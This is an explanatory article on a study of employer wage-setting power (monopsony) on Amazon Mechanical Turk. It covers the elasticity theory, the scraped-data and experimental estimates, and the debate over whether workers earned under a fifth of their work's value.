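# The Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri study of monopsony on Amazon Mechanical Turk

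## What is monopsony, and how could it exist on a site with thousands of employers?

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) estimated that an employer on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would have lost only about 1 percent of its workers by paying 10 percent less. The paper was written by Arindrajit Dube, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Jeff Jacobs and Suresh Naidu of Columbia University, and Siddharth Suri of Microsoft Research. They published a version in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2020. Amazon closed the site on September 30, 2026.

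Economists call this kind of power over pay monopsony power. Joan Robinson introduced the word to economics in a 1933 book, and its Greek roots mean a single buyer. This causes a lot of confusion, because most economists who work on the subject no longer have a single employer in mind. *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the field by Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), defines the power by how workers respond to one employer's pay, however many other employers there are. An employer has monopsony power if it can pay less without losing all its workers.

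The labor supply elasticity facing the employer measures that response. It is the percentage change in the number of workers one employer attracts when it alone raises its pay by 1 percent. This differs from the response to a general rise in pay, because a person might work the same number of hours whatever the general level of pay and still switch employers for an extra cent.

Under perfect competition, the elasticity of labor supply to each employer is infinite. An employer can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, but if it offers a cent less, everyone leaves. On a graph of pay against workers, the supply curve it faces is flat. An employer with monopsony power faces an upward-sloping curve, so a pay cut drives away only some workers and a raise attracts some more. With an elasticity of 2, close to the median of the 73 studies that Caldwell and colleagues survey, an employer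 that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its workforce. Caldwell and colleagues treat an elasticity below about 10 as meaningful monopsony power.

### What an employer with this power would pay

The elasticity also gives a prediction about pay. Suppose each worker's output is worth *v* to the employer, who posts a single wage *w* and attracts *L* workers, where *L* rises with *w*. The employer's profit is

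(*v* − *w*) × *L*

A slightly higher wage brings in extra workers, each worth *v* − *w* in profit, but it also costs more for every worker who would have come anyway. Profit is highest where the gain and the cost cancel out. Writing *L*′ for the number of extra workers per extra dollar of pay, that means (*v* − *w*) × *L*′ = *L*. The elasticity η is *w* × *L*′ / *L*, so dividing both sides by *w* × *L*′ gives (*v* − *w*) / *w* = 1/η, and rearranging gives the pay rule:

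*w* = η / (1 + η) × *v*

With an elasticity of 2, pay is two-thirds of what the work is worth. As the elasticity grows toward infinity, pay approaches the work's full value.

The cost of hiring leads to the same result. An extra worker costs the employer more than that worker's wage, because the employer must raise everyone's pay to attract them. The full cost is *w* × (1 + 1/η). Suppose an employer has 100 workers at $10 each and faces an elasticity of 2. Hiring a 101st worker increases the workforce by 1 percent, so the employer must raise pay by half a percent, to $10.05. The new worker costs $10.05 and the raise for the other hundred costs another $5, so the total is about $15, or one and a half times the wage. If a worker's output is worth $15, the employer stops hiring at this point. It pays $10 for work worth $15, or two-thirds of the work's value, as the pay rule predicts.

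The example depends on the raise going to everyone. An employer who knew which workers would have stayed for $10 could have kept paying them $10 and saved the $5. Dube and colleagues therefore define monopsony by two features: the employer sets the wage, and it cannot pay different workers different wages for the same job.

The pay rule also assumes that the employer maximizes profit and can attract workers only through pay. An employer can have monopsony power without using it. For example, if a minimum wage forces an employer to pay workers the full value of their output, the employer still has that power, because most of them would stay through a pay cut if one were legal.

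### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. Employers, called requesters, posted Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), usually in batches of similar items at one fixed price per item. In an interview for Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren’t* (2018), Naidu gave tagging images and transcribing audio as typical examples. He also said that many scientists and engineers used the site to produce labeled data for training AI systems.

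A worker browsed the list, picked a HIT, did it and submitted the result, without bargaining over the price. The requester then either approved the work, in which case Amazon passed on the payment, or rejected it, in which case the worker got nothing. Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, describe how this favored requesters, who could reject work without giving a reason and sometimes kept the work they rejected. Each decision counted toward the worker's approval rating, which determined what other HITs the worker could take. The site gave requesters no such rating, and workers could not see how often a requester refused to pay. Two outside researchers built a browser extension, Turkopticon, to let workers rate requesters.

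In the years that Dube and colleagues studied, a requester could limit a HIT to workers above a certain approval rate or in a certain country, but could do little to pay different workers different amounts. That fits the simple monopsony model rather well, since in that model an employer posts a single wage and each worker decides whether to accept it.

But posting a wage does not by itself give an employer power, and there were good reasons to expect employers on Mechanical Turk to have very little. The site had no legal barriers to entry and no noncompete clauses, and the study's data from 2014 to 2017 include more than 41,000 requesters, as employers there are called. A dissatisfied worker could switch to another requester without giving notice or moving house. Naidu told Good Authority that in a competitive market, a 10 percent raise might double or triple the number of people who accept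 a job. In slides for a July conference, Dube and colleagues (2018) called the site a "tough test" for monopsony.

The economist Alan Manning's 2003 book, *Monopsony in Motion*, argued that the difficulty of finding another job gives even small employers power over pay. Kuhn (2004) reviewed the book in *Is monopsony the right way to model labor markets?* and was not convinced that this describes most firms in the long run. In a passage that Dube and colleagues quote, Kuhn expected such power to matter even less in the near future, because "information technology has the potential to reduce search frictions". Mechanical Turk is a nearly pure example of that technology.

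### Too few employers?

The oldest explanation of monopsony power is that workers have few employers to choose from, and a small group of requesters did dominate the listings on Mechanical Turk. Kingsley and colleagues analyzed a copy of the site's listings from August 8, 2014, and found that 10 percent of requesters had posted about 98 to 99 percent of the tasks. Suri also worked on this analysis, with Kingsley and Gray, and the three had already addressed monopsony directly in a 2014 working paper, *Monopsony and the Crowd*, which they posted online in 2018.

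The figure proves little because it counts tasks, and one batch in the data held 39,588 of them. A single company with many images to label can therefore count for more than thousands of researchers with one survey each. Dube and colleagues point out that the skew could mean that some requesters had much more productive uses for the labor than others. A tenth of the requesters in their own data would still be more than 4,000 employers, though not all were active at the same time. Kingsley and colleagues thought concentration gave requesters more power, but said they had no evidence that requesters systematically paid less than the work was worth.

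Theory makes concentration an even weaker explanation. Suppose workers know about every job and care only about pay. In the standard model of competition among a few large employers, which Caldwell and colleagues set out, the elasticity facing one employer equals the elasticity of the whole market divided by that employer's share of employment. A requester with 1 percent of the work would therefore face an elasticity a hundred times the market's. For that requester's elasticity to be 0.1, the market's would have to be 0.001, so doubling pay across the entire site would bring in practically no extra work. Something other than concentration must have kept workers from moving to whoever paid more.

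### The trouble of finding a better task

Manning attributes monopsony to search costs. If each worker hears of only a few offers and takes the best one, an employer who pays badly can still hire those who heard of nothing better. In practice, Mechanical Turk did little to solve this problem, even though it put all its offers on one website.

*Task Search in a Human Computation Market* (Chilton, Horton and colleagues, 2010) lists the six ways a worker could sort HITs: by creation date, number available, reward, expiration date, title, and time allotted. Workers could not sort by hourly pay. The reward was the price per task, and the time allotted was a limit set by the requester, not the time the work would take. A 5-cent task that takes ten seconds pays $18 an hour and a 50-cent task that takes ten minutes pays $3 an hour, yet sorting by reward puts the second far above the first. The list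 did not show the risk of rejection either.

Chilton and colleagues also tested how much a task's place in the list mattered. They posted the same short survey several times with different settings. One posting paid 1 cent and was set up to appear at or near the top under each of the six sort options. Another paid 5 cents and appeared deep in the middle of every list. The 1-cent posting recruited 70 people in five hours, while the 5-cent one took seven days to recruit 58. Over the first day, the 1-cent posting filled roughly 30 times faster. Paying five times as much did not make up for a bad position, though part of the gap may be due to the keyword "survey", which some workers searched for and only the 1-cent posting carried.

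Workers knew about the problem and swapped tips on outside forums. In 2014, Kingsley and colleagues posted a task that asked people to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Almost half of the 4,856 responses came through these forums, which Kingsley and colleagues take as a sign of how little information the site itself provided. The forums must also have made good tasks easier to find, which reduced some of the friction, but workers had to use them on their own unpaid time.

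### Different people like different tasks

Dube and colleagues favor an explanation based on differences in what workers like doing, which can hold even with many employers and easy search. One person finds transcription soothing and another can't stand it, but a requester can't tell them apart, so it has to post one price for everybody. If it cuts that price, it loses the people who were nearly indifferent between this task and another, and keeps those who like the task.

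The usual way to model this gives each worker a private, random liking for each task, on top of the value of the pay. Under standard assumptions about how these likings vary, the share of workers who choose task *j* is

*w*ⱼ^η / (sum of *w*^η over all tasks)

Here η is larger when pay matters more relative to the spread of tastes. If two requesters are alike except that one pays 10 percent more, the better payer attracts more than a hundred times as many workers when η is 50, 21 percent more when η is 2, and about 1 percent more when η is 0.1.

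Monopsony can survive thousands of employers because a requester with a tiny share of the market faces an elasticity of practically η, regardless of how many other requesters there are. A thousand new requesters would shrink everyone's share of the work without making workers more sensitive to pay. Naidu and Posner (2020), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, argue more generally that much monopsony power remains even with free entry, many employers and no collusion. Antitrust enforcement, which targets mergers and no-poaching agreements, cannot address this remaining power.

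Dube and colleagues favor tastes as the explanation mostly by elimination. The site had many requesters per worker, which is evidence against concentration, and all the tasks were in one place, which is evidence against search costs. The argument about concentration is convincing, but the one about search is weaker, given what Chilton and colleagues found. Dube and colleagues themselves say in their conclusion that the difficulty of searching for alternatives may have made matters worse, and Naidu told Good Authority that all three causes were at work on the site. Based on studies of other labor markets, the later review by Caldwell and colleagues calls differences between jobs "likely the dominant source" of employers' power in general, but it leaves open how much each cause matters in any particular market.

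The formula above can also describe workers who have no special tastes and only want the task that pays best for their time. To find it, they would have to open each HIT, guess how long it takes, and look up whether the requester pays reliably. That is hardly worth doing for a task that pays a few cents, so they look briefly and make many mistakes. Economists call this rational inattention. Dube and colleagues cite a general proof that the effort of comparing options can produce exactly the same choice shares as varied tastes. Even with better data of the same kind, someone who sees only the posted pay and how many people accepted cannot tell whether a worker chose transcription because they like it or because they didn't have time to compare tasks.

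The two explanations imply different remedies. A button that sorted HITs by estimated hourly pay would do little for people who already have the tasks they like. If workers are choosing with incomplete information, though, it could raise the elasticity considerably, and so raise the pay that requesters had to offer. Dube and colleagues thought such a fix might be easy, and suggested using their statistical predictions of how quickly a HIT would fill as a rough score of its attractiveness.

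## How did the study measure employers' power, and what did it find?

Outsiders could not see how many Mechanical Turk workers viewed a HIT and skipped it, but they could see how long each batch stayed listed. Dube and colleagues used that time as a proxy for workers' willingness to accept the work, then compared the result with five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random.

### Timing how long tasks took to fill

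Suppose a batch has 100 HITs, ten workers an hour come across it, and half of them do one HIT each. The batch fills in 20 hours. If higher pay raises the share who accept by 1 percent, the batch takes about 1 percent less time to fill. So if workers come across tasks at a steady rate, the percentage drop in filling time for each extra 1 percent of pay equals the elasticity. This is a recruitment elasticity because it measures how pay affects whether workers take up a task.

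The data came from two scrapers, programs that copy information from web pages. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University ran one from January 2014 to February 2016. It looked for new batches every six minutes and then checked each batch every minute until workers had taken all the HITs. Dube and colleagues ran the other from May 2016 until Amazon banned it in August 2017. It saved the whole list every 30 minutes at first, and every 10 minutes from the end of May 2017. After cleaning, the combined data covered 644,873 batches. In the earlier data, the average batch paid 38 cents per HIT and stayed up for more than two days.

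The second scraper missed any batch that appeared and filled between two snapshots. If it missed well-paid batches more often than badly paid ones, the remaining data understate the effect of pay. A batch could also leave the list because it expired or the requester canceled it, in which case its time on the list is a poor measure of how willing workers were to do it.

A simple regression of filling time on pay gives a coefficient of +0.19, meaning that batches paying 10 percent more took about 2 percent longer to fill. The regression mixes the effect of pay with the effects of other differences between tasks, so it doesn't show that higher pay deters workers. For example, a ten-minute transcription pays more than a ten-second image tag, but it also takes longer to find people willing to do it.

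Dube and colleagues first addressed this by comparing batches from the same requester, accounting for the hour of posting and the time limit. The coefficient changed sign, to −0.07, but its standard error was almost as large (0.067), so the true value could easily be zero. The same requester might also post both easy and hard tasks, so the batches could still differ in many ways that this comparison doesn't account for.

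### Removing the influence of everything but pay

Their main approach was double machine learning, a method that Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) set out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. It starts from two equations, in which *Z* stands for the other recorded features of a batch:

log(duration) = −η × log(pay) + *g*(*Z*) + ε

log(pay) = *m*(*Z*) + μ

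The function *g* describes how a task's features affect the time it takes to fill, and *m* describes how they affect the pay it offers. Both functions are unknown and may be very complicated. The term μ is the part of pay that the features don't explain, and ε is the unexplained part of duration. The goal is to estimate the elasticity, η, without guessing the shape of *g* or *m*.

Dube and colleagues turned each batch of tasks into a long row of numbers. Some described its size, time limit, required qualifications and requester. Others described its text, including the words and short phrases it used, the topics it resembled, and whether it contained words such as "easy", "fun" or "transcribe". There were about 800,000 words and phrases, so they kept only the 200 that best predicted pay or duration.

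They then split the batches in half and used one half to train two random forests, one to predict log pay and the other to predict log duration. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random subset of the features, and averages their predictions. Random forests predicted better than the five other algorithms they tried.

Next, they used the trained forests to predict pay and duration for the half of the data that the forests had not seen, and subtracted the predictions from the actual values. Suppose the forests predict that a survey will pay 50 cents and take 10 hours to fill, but it pays 60 cents and takes 9 hours 48 minutes. It paid 20 percent more than predicted and filled 2 percent sooner, which on its own would suggest an elasticity of about 0.1. Many other things affect how fast a single batch fills, so it takes hundreds of thousands of batches to reveal a pattern.

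Finally, they swapped the halves, repeated the procedure, and averaged the two results. For each half, the estimate is the slope of a line through these leftovers, or residuals, with the sign reversed:

η = −(sum of pay residual × duration residual) / (sum of pay residual²)

The method is called "double" because it removes the predicted influence of task features from both pay and duration. Prediction algorithms smooth over detail, so some of that influence always remains in the duration residuals. If pay were not adjusted too, the estimated effect of pay would include this remaining influence. When both are adjusted, an error in one prediction biases the estimate little unless the other prediction has a related error. Swapping halves ensures that no forest predicts the batches it was trained on, because it can partly fit their random noise, which would distort the residuals.

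### What the scraped data showed

In the March 2018 working paper, double machine learning gave a coefficient of −0.08 for all batches together. At that rate, a requester who doubled the pay on a batch that took ten hours to fill would have saved about 34 minutes. Dube and colleagues revised the estimates in their July 2018 slides:

| Estimate | March 2018 | July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | +0.186 | +0.186 |
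| Same requester, hour and time limit | −0.071 | −0.060 |
| Double machine learning, all batches | −0.084 | −0.096 |
| The same, also comparing within requester, hour and time limit | −0.059 | −0.079 |
| Double machine learning, 2014–2016 | −0.037 | −0.030 |
| Double machine learning, May 2016–May 2017 | −0.169 | −0.181 |
| Double machine learning, May–August 2017 | −0.076 | −0.198 |

The 2020 article probably uses the July figures. Its abstract puts the elasticity at "around 0.1", and its appendix, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, reports the same prediction accuracy as the July slides. The appendix also splits the batches into six types of task, such as surveys and checking data, and the elasticity estimates for all six fall roughly between 0.04 and 0.12.

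The double machine learning estimates are all very low, but they are not very stable. The one for summer 2017 more than doubled between March and July 2018, although the number of batches stayed the same. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, use the study to show that this kind of estimate can vary enough between reasonable prediction algorithms to change the economic conclusion. Dube and colleagues sensibly chose the algorithm that predicted best, but Ahrens and colleagues point out that it is hard to know in advance which one is right.

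The method can also adjust only for influences it has data on. If a requester paid extra because a task was unpleasant in a way the listing didn't mention, the task would appear to pay well and still fill slowly. Dube and colleagues argue that this isn't a big problem, because the double machine learning result barely changes when they compare batches within the same requester, hour and time limit. This check offers some reassurance, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences between tasks from the same requester.

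The forests may also have used a feature that should have been excluded, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The appendix lists the average number of HITs per hour that workers completed in each batch as a feature, and this is nearly the same as how fast the batch filled. If better pay makes workers complete HITs faster, and the forest uses that speed to predict duration, the prediction already contains the effect of pay, and little of it remains in the residuals. This would make the elasticity look smaller than it was. The forests predicted duration best in the 2014–2016 data, explaining about 89 percent of the variation, and that period also has the lowest elasticity. This may be relevant, but other differences between the datasets could explain it.

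### Will workers who have started continue for less?

Experiments avoid these problems because a researcher who sets pay at random knows that it is unrelated to anything else about the task. Dube and colleagues looked at 18 earlier studies of Mechanical Turk and used five. They left out many of the others because the researchers had posted different pay rates one after another, so the time of day or the workers online changed along with the pay. They could not get the data for three of the studies.

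Two of the five experiments measure a retention elasticity. In *The Online Laboratory*, Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) paid people 30 cents to answer some questions and copy out a paragraph from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, machine-translated into Tagalog so that workers couldn't find it online or use a spell-checker. They then offered each person a second paragraph for a randomly chosen 1, 5, 15 or 25 cents, and 48, 76, 94 and 92 percent accepted, respectively.

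Multiplying the pay by 25 did not quite double the number of people who accepted. Dube and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.23. Almost all of the response came at the bottom of the pay range, and there was none between 15 and 25 cents. This is partly because a raise cannot attract many more people when 94 percent already accept.

*Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2018) reports the other retention experiment, from 2016. The experiment tested whether workers treat 10 cents as much better than 9, the way shoppers are thought to treat $10.00 as much more than $9.99. Workers earned 10 cents for answering a short survey and checking a page from a US slave census for marks in the column for fugitives. Those who said they were on the site mainly for money or skills were then offered a random amount between 5 and 15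 cents to check 6 or 12 more pages.

There was no jump at 10 cents, and workers responded little to pay. Among 5,184 workers, the elasticity was 0.05, or 0.08 after accounting for workers' characteristics. Experienced workers were not consistently more responsive. The elasticity was 0.12 among those who spent more than ten hours on the site and worked mainly for money, but in the earlier transcription experiment that group responded slightly less than everyone else, at 0.19.

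The working paper's introduction gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for these two experiments, but the values in its results table run from 0.05 to 0.24.

### Showing each worker a single price

Retention experiments start with people who have already accepted a job, so they don't show how pay affects who accepts one. That is harder to test because if a researcher posts the same task twice at different rates of pay, workers will see both and most will choose the better-paid one. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, solved this problem with a design that Dube and colleagues call a "honeypot".

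Ho and colleagues first posted a HIT that paid 5 cents to anyone who agreed to hear about future tasks. They randomly divided the people who signed up into groups and posted a separate HIT for each group, visible only to its members. Each worker saw the new task at only one pay rate, alongside all the ordinary tasks on the site. This closely resembles what happens when one requester changes its pay and the others don't.

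Ho and colleagues also emailed each worker a link to the task, so their experiment differed somewhat from ordinary browsing. When workers browse, a better-paid HIT might attract more of them partly because some sort the list by reward. Workers who follow a link skip the list, so the experiment could miss that part of the response.

Workers had to say whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Ho and colleagues were studying how bonuses affect the quality of work, and one of their four groups of 200 could earn a bonus for accuracy. Dube and colleagues dropped that group and compared the other three, two of which were offered 50 cents and one $1.50. One of the 50-cent groups also received a surprise dollar, but only after accepting. Tripling the pay had little effect on how many people accepted, and the estimated elasticity is 0.05.

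In one experiment, Yin, Gray and Suri randomly divided 1,800 workers into three groups of 600 and offered them 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether an Amazon product review was positive or negative. At 3 cents, 357 workers accepted, and at 5 cents, 371 did. Raising the pay by 67 percent attracted only 3.9 percent more workers, so the elasticity is 3.9 / 67, or about 0.06. Measuring both changes from the midpoint, which treats a raise and a cut alike, gives 0.08. Dube and colleagues get 0.07 by fitting a curve to all three groups.

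Those 14 extra workers could easily be luck. If two groups of 600 saw the same offer, and about 60 percent of people tended to accept, the numbers who accepted would typically differ by about 17. The 4-cent group had the fewest takers, at 351. But the experiment still narrows down the elasticity. The margin of error runs from about −0.11 to 0.26, a range that includes zero but is far below 2, the typical figure in other labor markets.

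In the third honeypot experiment, Hsieh and Kocielnik asked people to think of uses for a brick. When offered nothing, 68 of 131 people accepted, compared with 52 of 89 at 5 cents and 82 of 118 at 25 cents. The elasticity is 0.12, the only one from the three experiments that is clearly above zero. Dube and colleagues could not get the original data, so they rebuilt a dataset from these counts after talking to the researchers. The counts are enough to compare acceptance rates, but they don't allow checks that need data on individual workers, such as whether the groups were alike.

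| Experiment | Workers | Pay offered | Elasticity | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (retention) | 328 | 1 to 25 cents | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Census tagging (retention) | 5,184 | 5 to 15 cents | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Comparing images (recruitment) | 600 | 50 cents or $1.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Judging reviews (recruitment) | 1,800 | 3 to 5 cents | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.26 |
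| Uses for a brick (recruitment) | 338 | 0 to 25 cents | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |

Combining the three recruitment experiments gives an elasticity of 0.06, which is just distinguishable from zero. Dube and colleagues report an average of 0.14 across all five experiments, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Applying the weights they describe to the figures in their tables gives about 0.12, but the difference hardly matters. The average obscures variation between experiments, though. The two retention estimates are too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation, so workers probably cared more about pay in some settings than in others.

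### How much the agreement is worth

The most comparable estimates of the decision to take up a task are 0.06 from the recruitment experiments and, from the scraped data, 0.08 in the working paper and 0.10 in the revision. The scraped data cover nearly the whole market, but pay was not randomly assigned. The experiments did randomize pay, but they covered only five tasks, all posted by researchers, and people may treat a researcher's unusual task differently from ordinary work. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, the low result would be a mistake only if separate problems had led both to about the same wrong answer.

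Both estimates might be somewhat too low. The scrapers missed fast-filling batches, and the forests may have absorbed some of the effect of pay. In the honeypot experiments, the people invited had already said they were interested, and more than half of them accepted even the lowest offer. A raise could therefore increase acceptance less than on the open site, where most people who see a HIT don't take it. The standard model of choice, in which pay acts on the odds of accepting, gives a rough idea of the difference. In the review experiment, those odds rose by about 10 percent between 3 and 5 cents. If only a tiny share of workers had been accepting to begin with, the same change in odds would imply an elasticity of about 0.19 instead of 0.07, which is still about a tenth of the typical figure elsewhere.

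People can also behave differently in an experiment than in their normal work. In *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) studied this among workers in Great Britain on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for paid studies. The same workers reacted much less to unexpected changes in pay during an ordinary week than in an experiment that kept the pay on display, apparently because they often failed to notice the changes. Adamo and Cantarella measured how much people work when their pay changes, not how they choose between employers, so their estimates can't be used to correct those of Dube and colleagues. But if the same inattention affected choices between tasks on Mechanical Turk, the experiments would, in this respect, have made workers look more sensitive to pay than they normally were.

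## Were workers paid less than a fifth of what their work was worth?

Dube and colleagues concluded that Mechanical Turk workers earned less than 20 percent of what their work was worth to requesters. They had no data on that value, so they inferred it from the elasticities by assuming that requesters had chosen the most profitable pay. The figure depends heavily on that assumption.

### From elasticities to a share of the work's value

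Their model describes a job with two stages, like the ones in the retention experiments. A requester posts a price *w*₁ to attract workers, then offers those who accept a further payment *w*₂ to continue. If the completed work is worth *v*, the requester's expected profit from each worker who sees the job is

(*v* − *w*₁ − *w*₂) × *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the worker accepts, which depends on *w*₁, and *P*₂ is the probability that they continue, which depends on *w*₂. Raising *w*₁ by 1 percent increases *P*₁ by η₁ percent, where η₁ is the recruitment elasticity, but it also reduces the profit on every completed job. The two effects cancel out when *w*₁ = η₁ × (*v* − *w*₁ − *w*₂). By the same reasoning, *w*₂ = η₂ × (*v* − *w*₁ − *w*₂), where η₂ is the retention elasticity. Adding these equations and writing *S* for η₁ + η₂ gives

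total pay / *v* = *S* / (1 + *S*)

This is the pay rule for a single wage, with the sum of the two elasticities in place of one.

The recruitment experiments gave an elasticity of 0.06. Adding the 0.05 from the census-tagging experiment makes *S* 0.11, so pay is about 10 percent of the work's value. Using the 0.23 from the transcription experiment instead makes *S* 0.29 and pay about 22 percent, slightly above the one-fifth limit that Dube and colleagues give. An ordinary HIT had no second stage, so only recruitment matters. An elasticity of 0.1 then implies that pay is 9 percent of the work's value.

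The formula also assumes that the second payment doesn't affect who accepts the job. If workers knew about it in advance, it would also help recruit them, and the most profitable pay would be somewhat higher.

### Did requesters pay as little as they could?

The formula gives what a profit-maximizing requester would pay for work of a known value. Dube and colleagues used it in reverse, to infer the value from the pay. At an elasticity of 0.1, it implies that a 5-cent HIT was worth 55 cents. But if the HIT was worth 10 cents and the requester hadn't tried paying less, the worker received half its value. Workers would have accepted the HIT at the same rate in both cases, so the study's data can't show which is right.

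Dube and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the claim holds only "if one believes that requesters are fully exploiting their monopsony power". Their results section gives the same figure without the condition. In *Examining the market power of on-demand labor platforms in the gig economy*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Works (2018) sensibly wrote that workers "might" be paid so little.

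To support the condition, Dube and colleagues cite Dube, Manning and Naidu's study of round-number wages, which estimated how far requesters strayed from the most profitable pay. However, monopsony power also means that such mistakes cost requesters little. Suppose a task is worth 22 cents and the elasticity is 0.1. The most profitable pay is 2 cents. A requester who pays 4 cents earns 2 cents less per task but gets 7 percent more work done, so its profit falls by less than 4 percent, while the workers' share of the value doubles to 18 percent. Paying 11 cents, half the task's value, would cost the requester about a third of its profit. A profit-seeking requester would therefore have had little reason to find the exact optimum, as long as it avoided paying anything close to full value.

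Some requesters weren't seeking profit. Many were researchers, and Dube and colleagues mention that the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, had set a minimum wage for crowdsourced work. Other requesters had a fixed batch of images to label and no deadline. Low pay would delay their labels but not reduce the number they eventually got, so they might have paid even less than the formula predicts.

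The formula also assumes that requesters post a single price and that paying more does not improve the quality of the work. Requesters usually did post a single price, although they could add bonuses for individual workers. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) describes an earlier Mechanical Turk experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which higher pay did not improve the work. That supports the second assumption, at least for simple tasks.

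### Power that employers don't use

In their 2026 review, Caldwell and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Mechanical Turk study, are much more cautious about this kind of calculation, because employers may leave much of their power unused even where no minimum wage restrains them.

One reason is that people may work less hard for lower pay, so a pay cut can reduce output per worker as well as the number of workers. Caldwell and colleagues built a model in which employers must pay enough to make losing the job a real threat. In one version, the employer can't tell in advance who will slack off, and the wage needed to keep people working attracts more applicants than there are jobs. Workers then receive the full value of their output even though the elasticity is low. In other versions, the effort problem narrows the gap between pay and the value of output without closing it, and can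 even widen it. On Mechanical Turk, requesters' right to reject work probably made high pay less necessary, but rejection is a weaker threat when the task pays only 3 cents.

Fairness norms can also keep employers from paying as little as they could. Caldwell and colleagues describe research on companies that brought in managers with business degrees. Pay fell, more workers quit and profits rose, but productivity stayed the same. Presumably the previous managers could also have cut pay but chose not to.

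If an employer also provides something workers value besides pay, such as flexible hours, the formula applies to the combined value of both, and pay alone is a poor guide to how well workers do. This matters on Mechanical Turk, where people could work whenever they liked and about half of those invited to think of uses for a brick did it without pay.

Caldwell and colleagues also check the pay rule against labor's share of national income. With an elasticity of 3, the average in their survey, the rule implies a share between 47 and 60 percent. The lower figure is well below labor's actual share, which suggests that employers in general pay more than the rule implies.

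The rule gives an even less plausible result for nurses. Dube and colleagues note that their estimate is close to that of Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, who studied legislated raises at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found an elasticity of about 0.1. If the rule held there, a nurse earning $60,000 would be worth more than $500,000 a year to the hospital. It is much more plausible that the elasticity was misleadingly low, or that a public hospital doesn't set wages this way.

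### Why was the elasticity so low?

Among the 73 studies that Caldwell and colleagues survey, the median elasticity is 1.9, the middle half of the estimates lie between 1.2 and 3.7, and a tenth are below about 0.4. Their survey lists the Mechanical Turk study at 0.14, its average across experiments, which makes it the fourth lowest. The nurse study is just below it, and the two lowest estimates are negative.

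The low elasticity may be partly due to the short time over which the study measured responses. Workers need time to find out who pays well. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study by Bassier and Manning in which the long-run elasticity, between 4 and 6, was more than three times the short-run one. A requester who always paid well on Mechanical Turk could similarly have attracted more workers over time, especially through the forums. The scraped data would miss most of this effect, because the prediction algorithms adjusted for each requester's average pay. But tripling 0.1 gives only 0.3, which is still very low. Uber drivers who were offered higher earnings for a single week had an elasticity of about 2.7, so a short horizon can't fully explain the low estimate.

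There is some evidence against another explanation, that the sums were too small for workers to care about, such as the 2 cents gained when pay rises from 3 to 5 cents. The elasticity was no higher in the image-comparison experiment, which offered 50 cents or $1.50, than in the lower-paid tasks. It also differed little between well-paid and badly paid HITs in the scraped data. And people sometimes do respond to small sums. In an experiment by Adamo and Cantarella, which paid between 1 and 22 pence per task, workers spent about 1.15 percent more time on the task when pay rose unexpectedly by 1 percent. In an ordinary week the response was only 0.3 to 0.4 percent, except among workers who could accurately recall what they had earned, which suggests that attention matters more than the size of the payment.

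Dube and colleagues prefer to explain the low elasticity by differences in workers' tastes. In the standard choice formula, an elasticity of 0.1 means that a HIT paying $50 would attract only about twice as many workers as an otherwise identical one paying 5 cents, which would require implausibly large differences in taste. The formula can't hold over such a wide range, but even over a narrower one, it seems more likely that many workers weren't comparing pay closely. The estimates also differ little between types of task, although tastes must vary more for some tasks than for others.

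The answer also depends on how researchers measure the elasticity. Other studies of Mechanical Turk found higher values, though still low compared with ordinary jobs. Horton and Chilton paid people to click back and forth between two bars, lowered the payment each round, and used the point at which people quit to estimate the lowest wage they would accept. The median was $1.38 an hour. At that wage, a 1 percent raise would increase the number of people willing to work by 0.43 percent. Dube and colleagues left this study out because its elasticity comes from a model of workers' behavior rather than a direct comparison of pay rates.

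Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2016), in *Asymmetric Labor-Supply Responses to Wage-Rate Changes*, randomly raised some workers' pay and cut others'. Cuts had twice as large an effect as raises on whether people worked at all. An elasticity estimated from raises would therefore understate how many workers a requester would lose by cutting the pay on a regular task. Caldwell and colleagues list an elasticity of 0.44 for the published version of the study.

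Pörtner and Hassairi (2018) make the most direct challenge in *What Labor Supply Elasticities Do Employers Face?*. They offered two types of job with large random differences in pay and found elasticities "close to unity", with no evidence of the strong employer power that earlier research suggested. The elasticities were considerably higher for the total amount of work done than for individual workers. This could explain part of the gap with the recruitment experiments, which counted only how many people accepted. It doesn't explain the gap with the scraped data, because a batch also fills faster if each worker does more of it.

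The pay rule turns these differences into very different conclusions about pay:

| Estimate | Elasticity | Pay as a share of the work's value |
|---|---|---|
| Dube and colleagues, with census tagging | 0.11 | 10% |
| Dube and colleagues, with transcription | 0.29 | 22% |
| Horton and Chilton | 0.43 | 30% |
| Doerrenberg and colleagues, as listed in the review | 0.44 | 31% |
| Pörtner and Hassairi, as listed in the review | 0.62 | 38% |
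| Pörtner and Hassairi, in their own summary | about 1 | about 50% |
| Median of the 73 studies | 1.9 | 66% |

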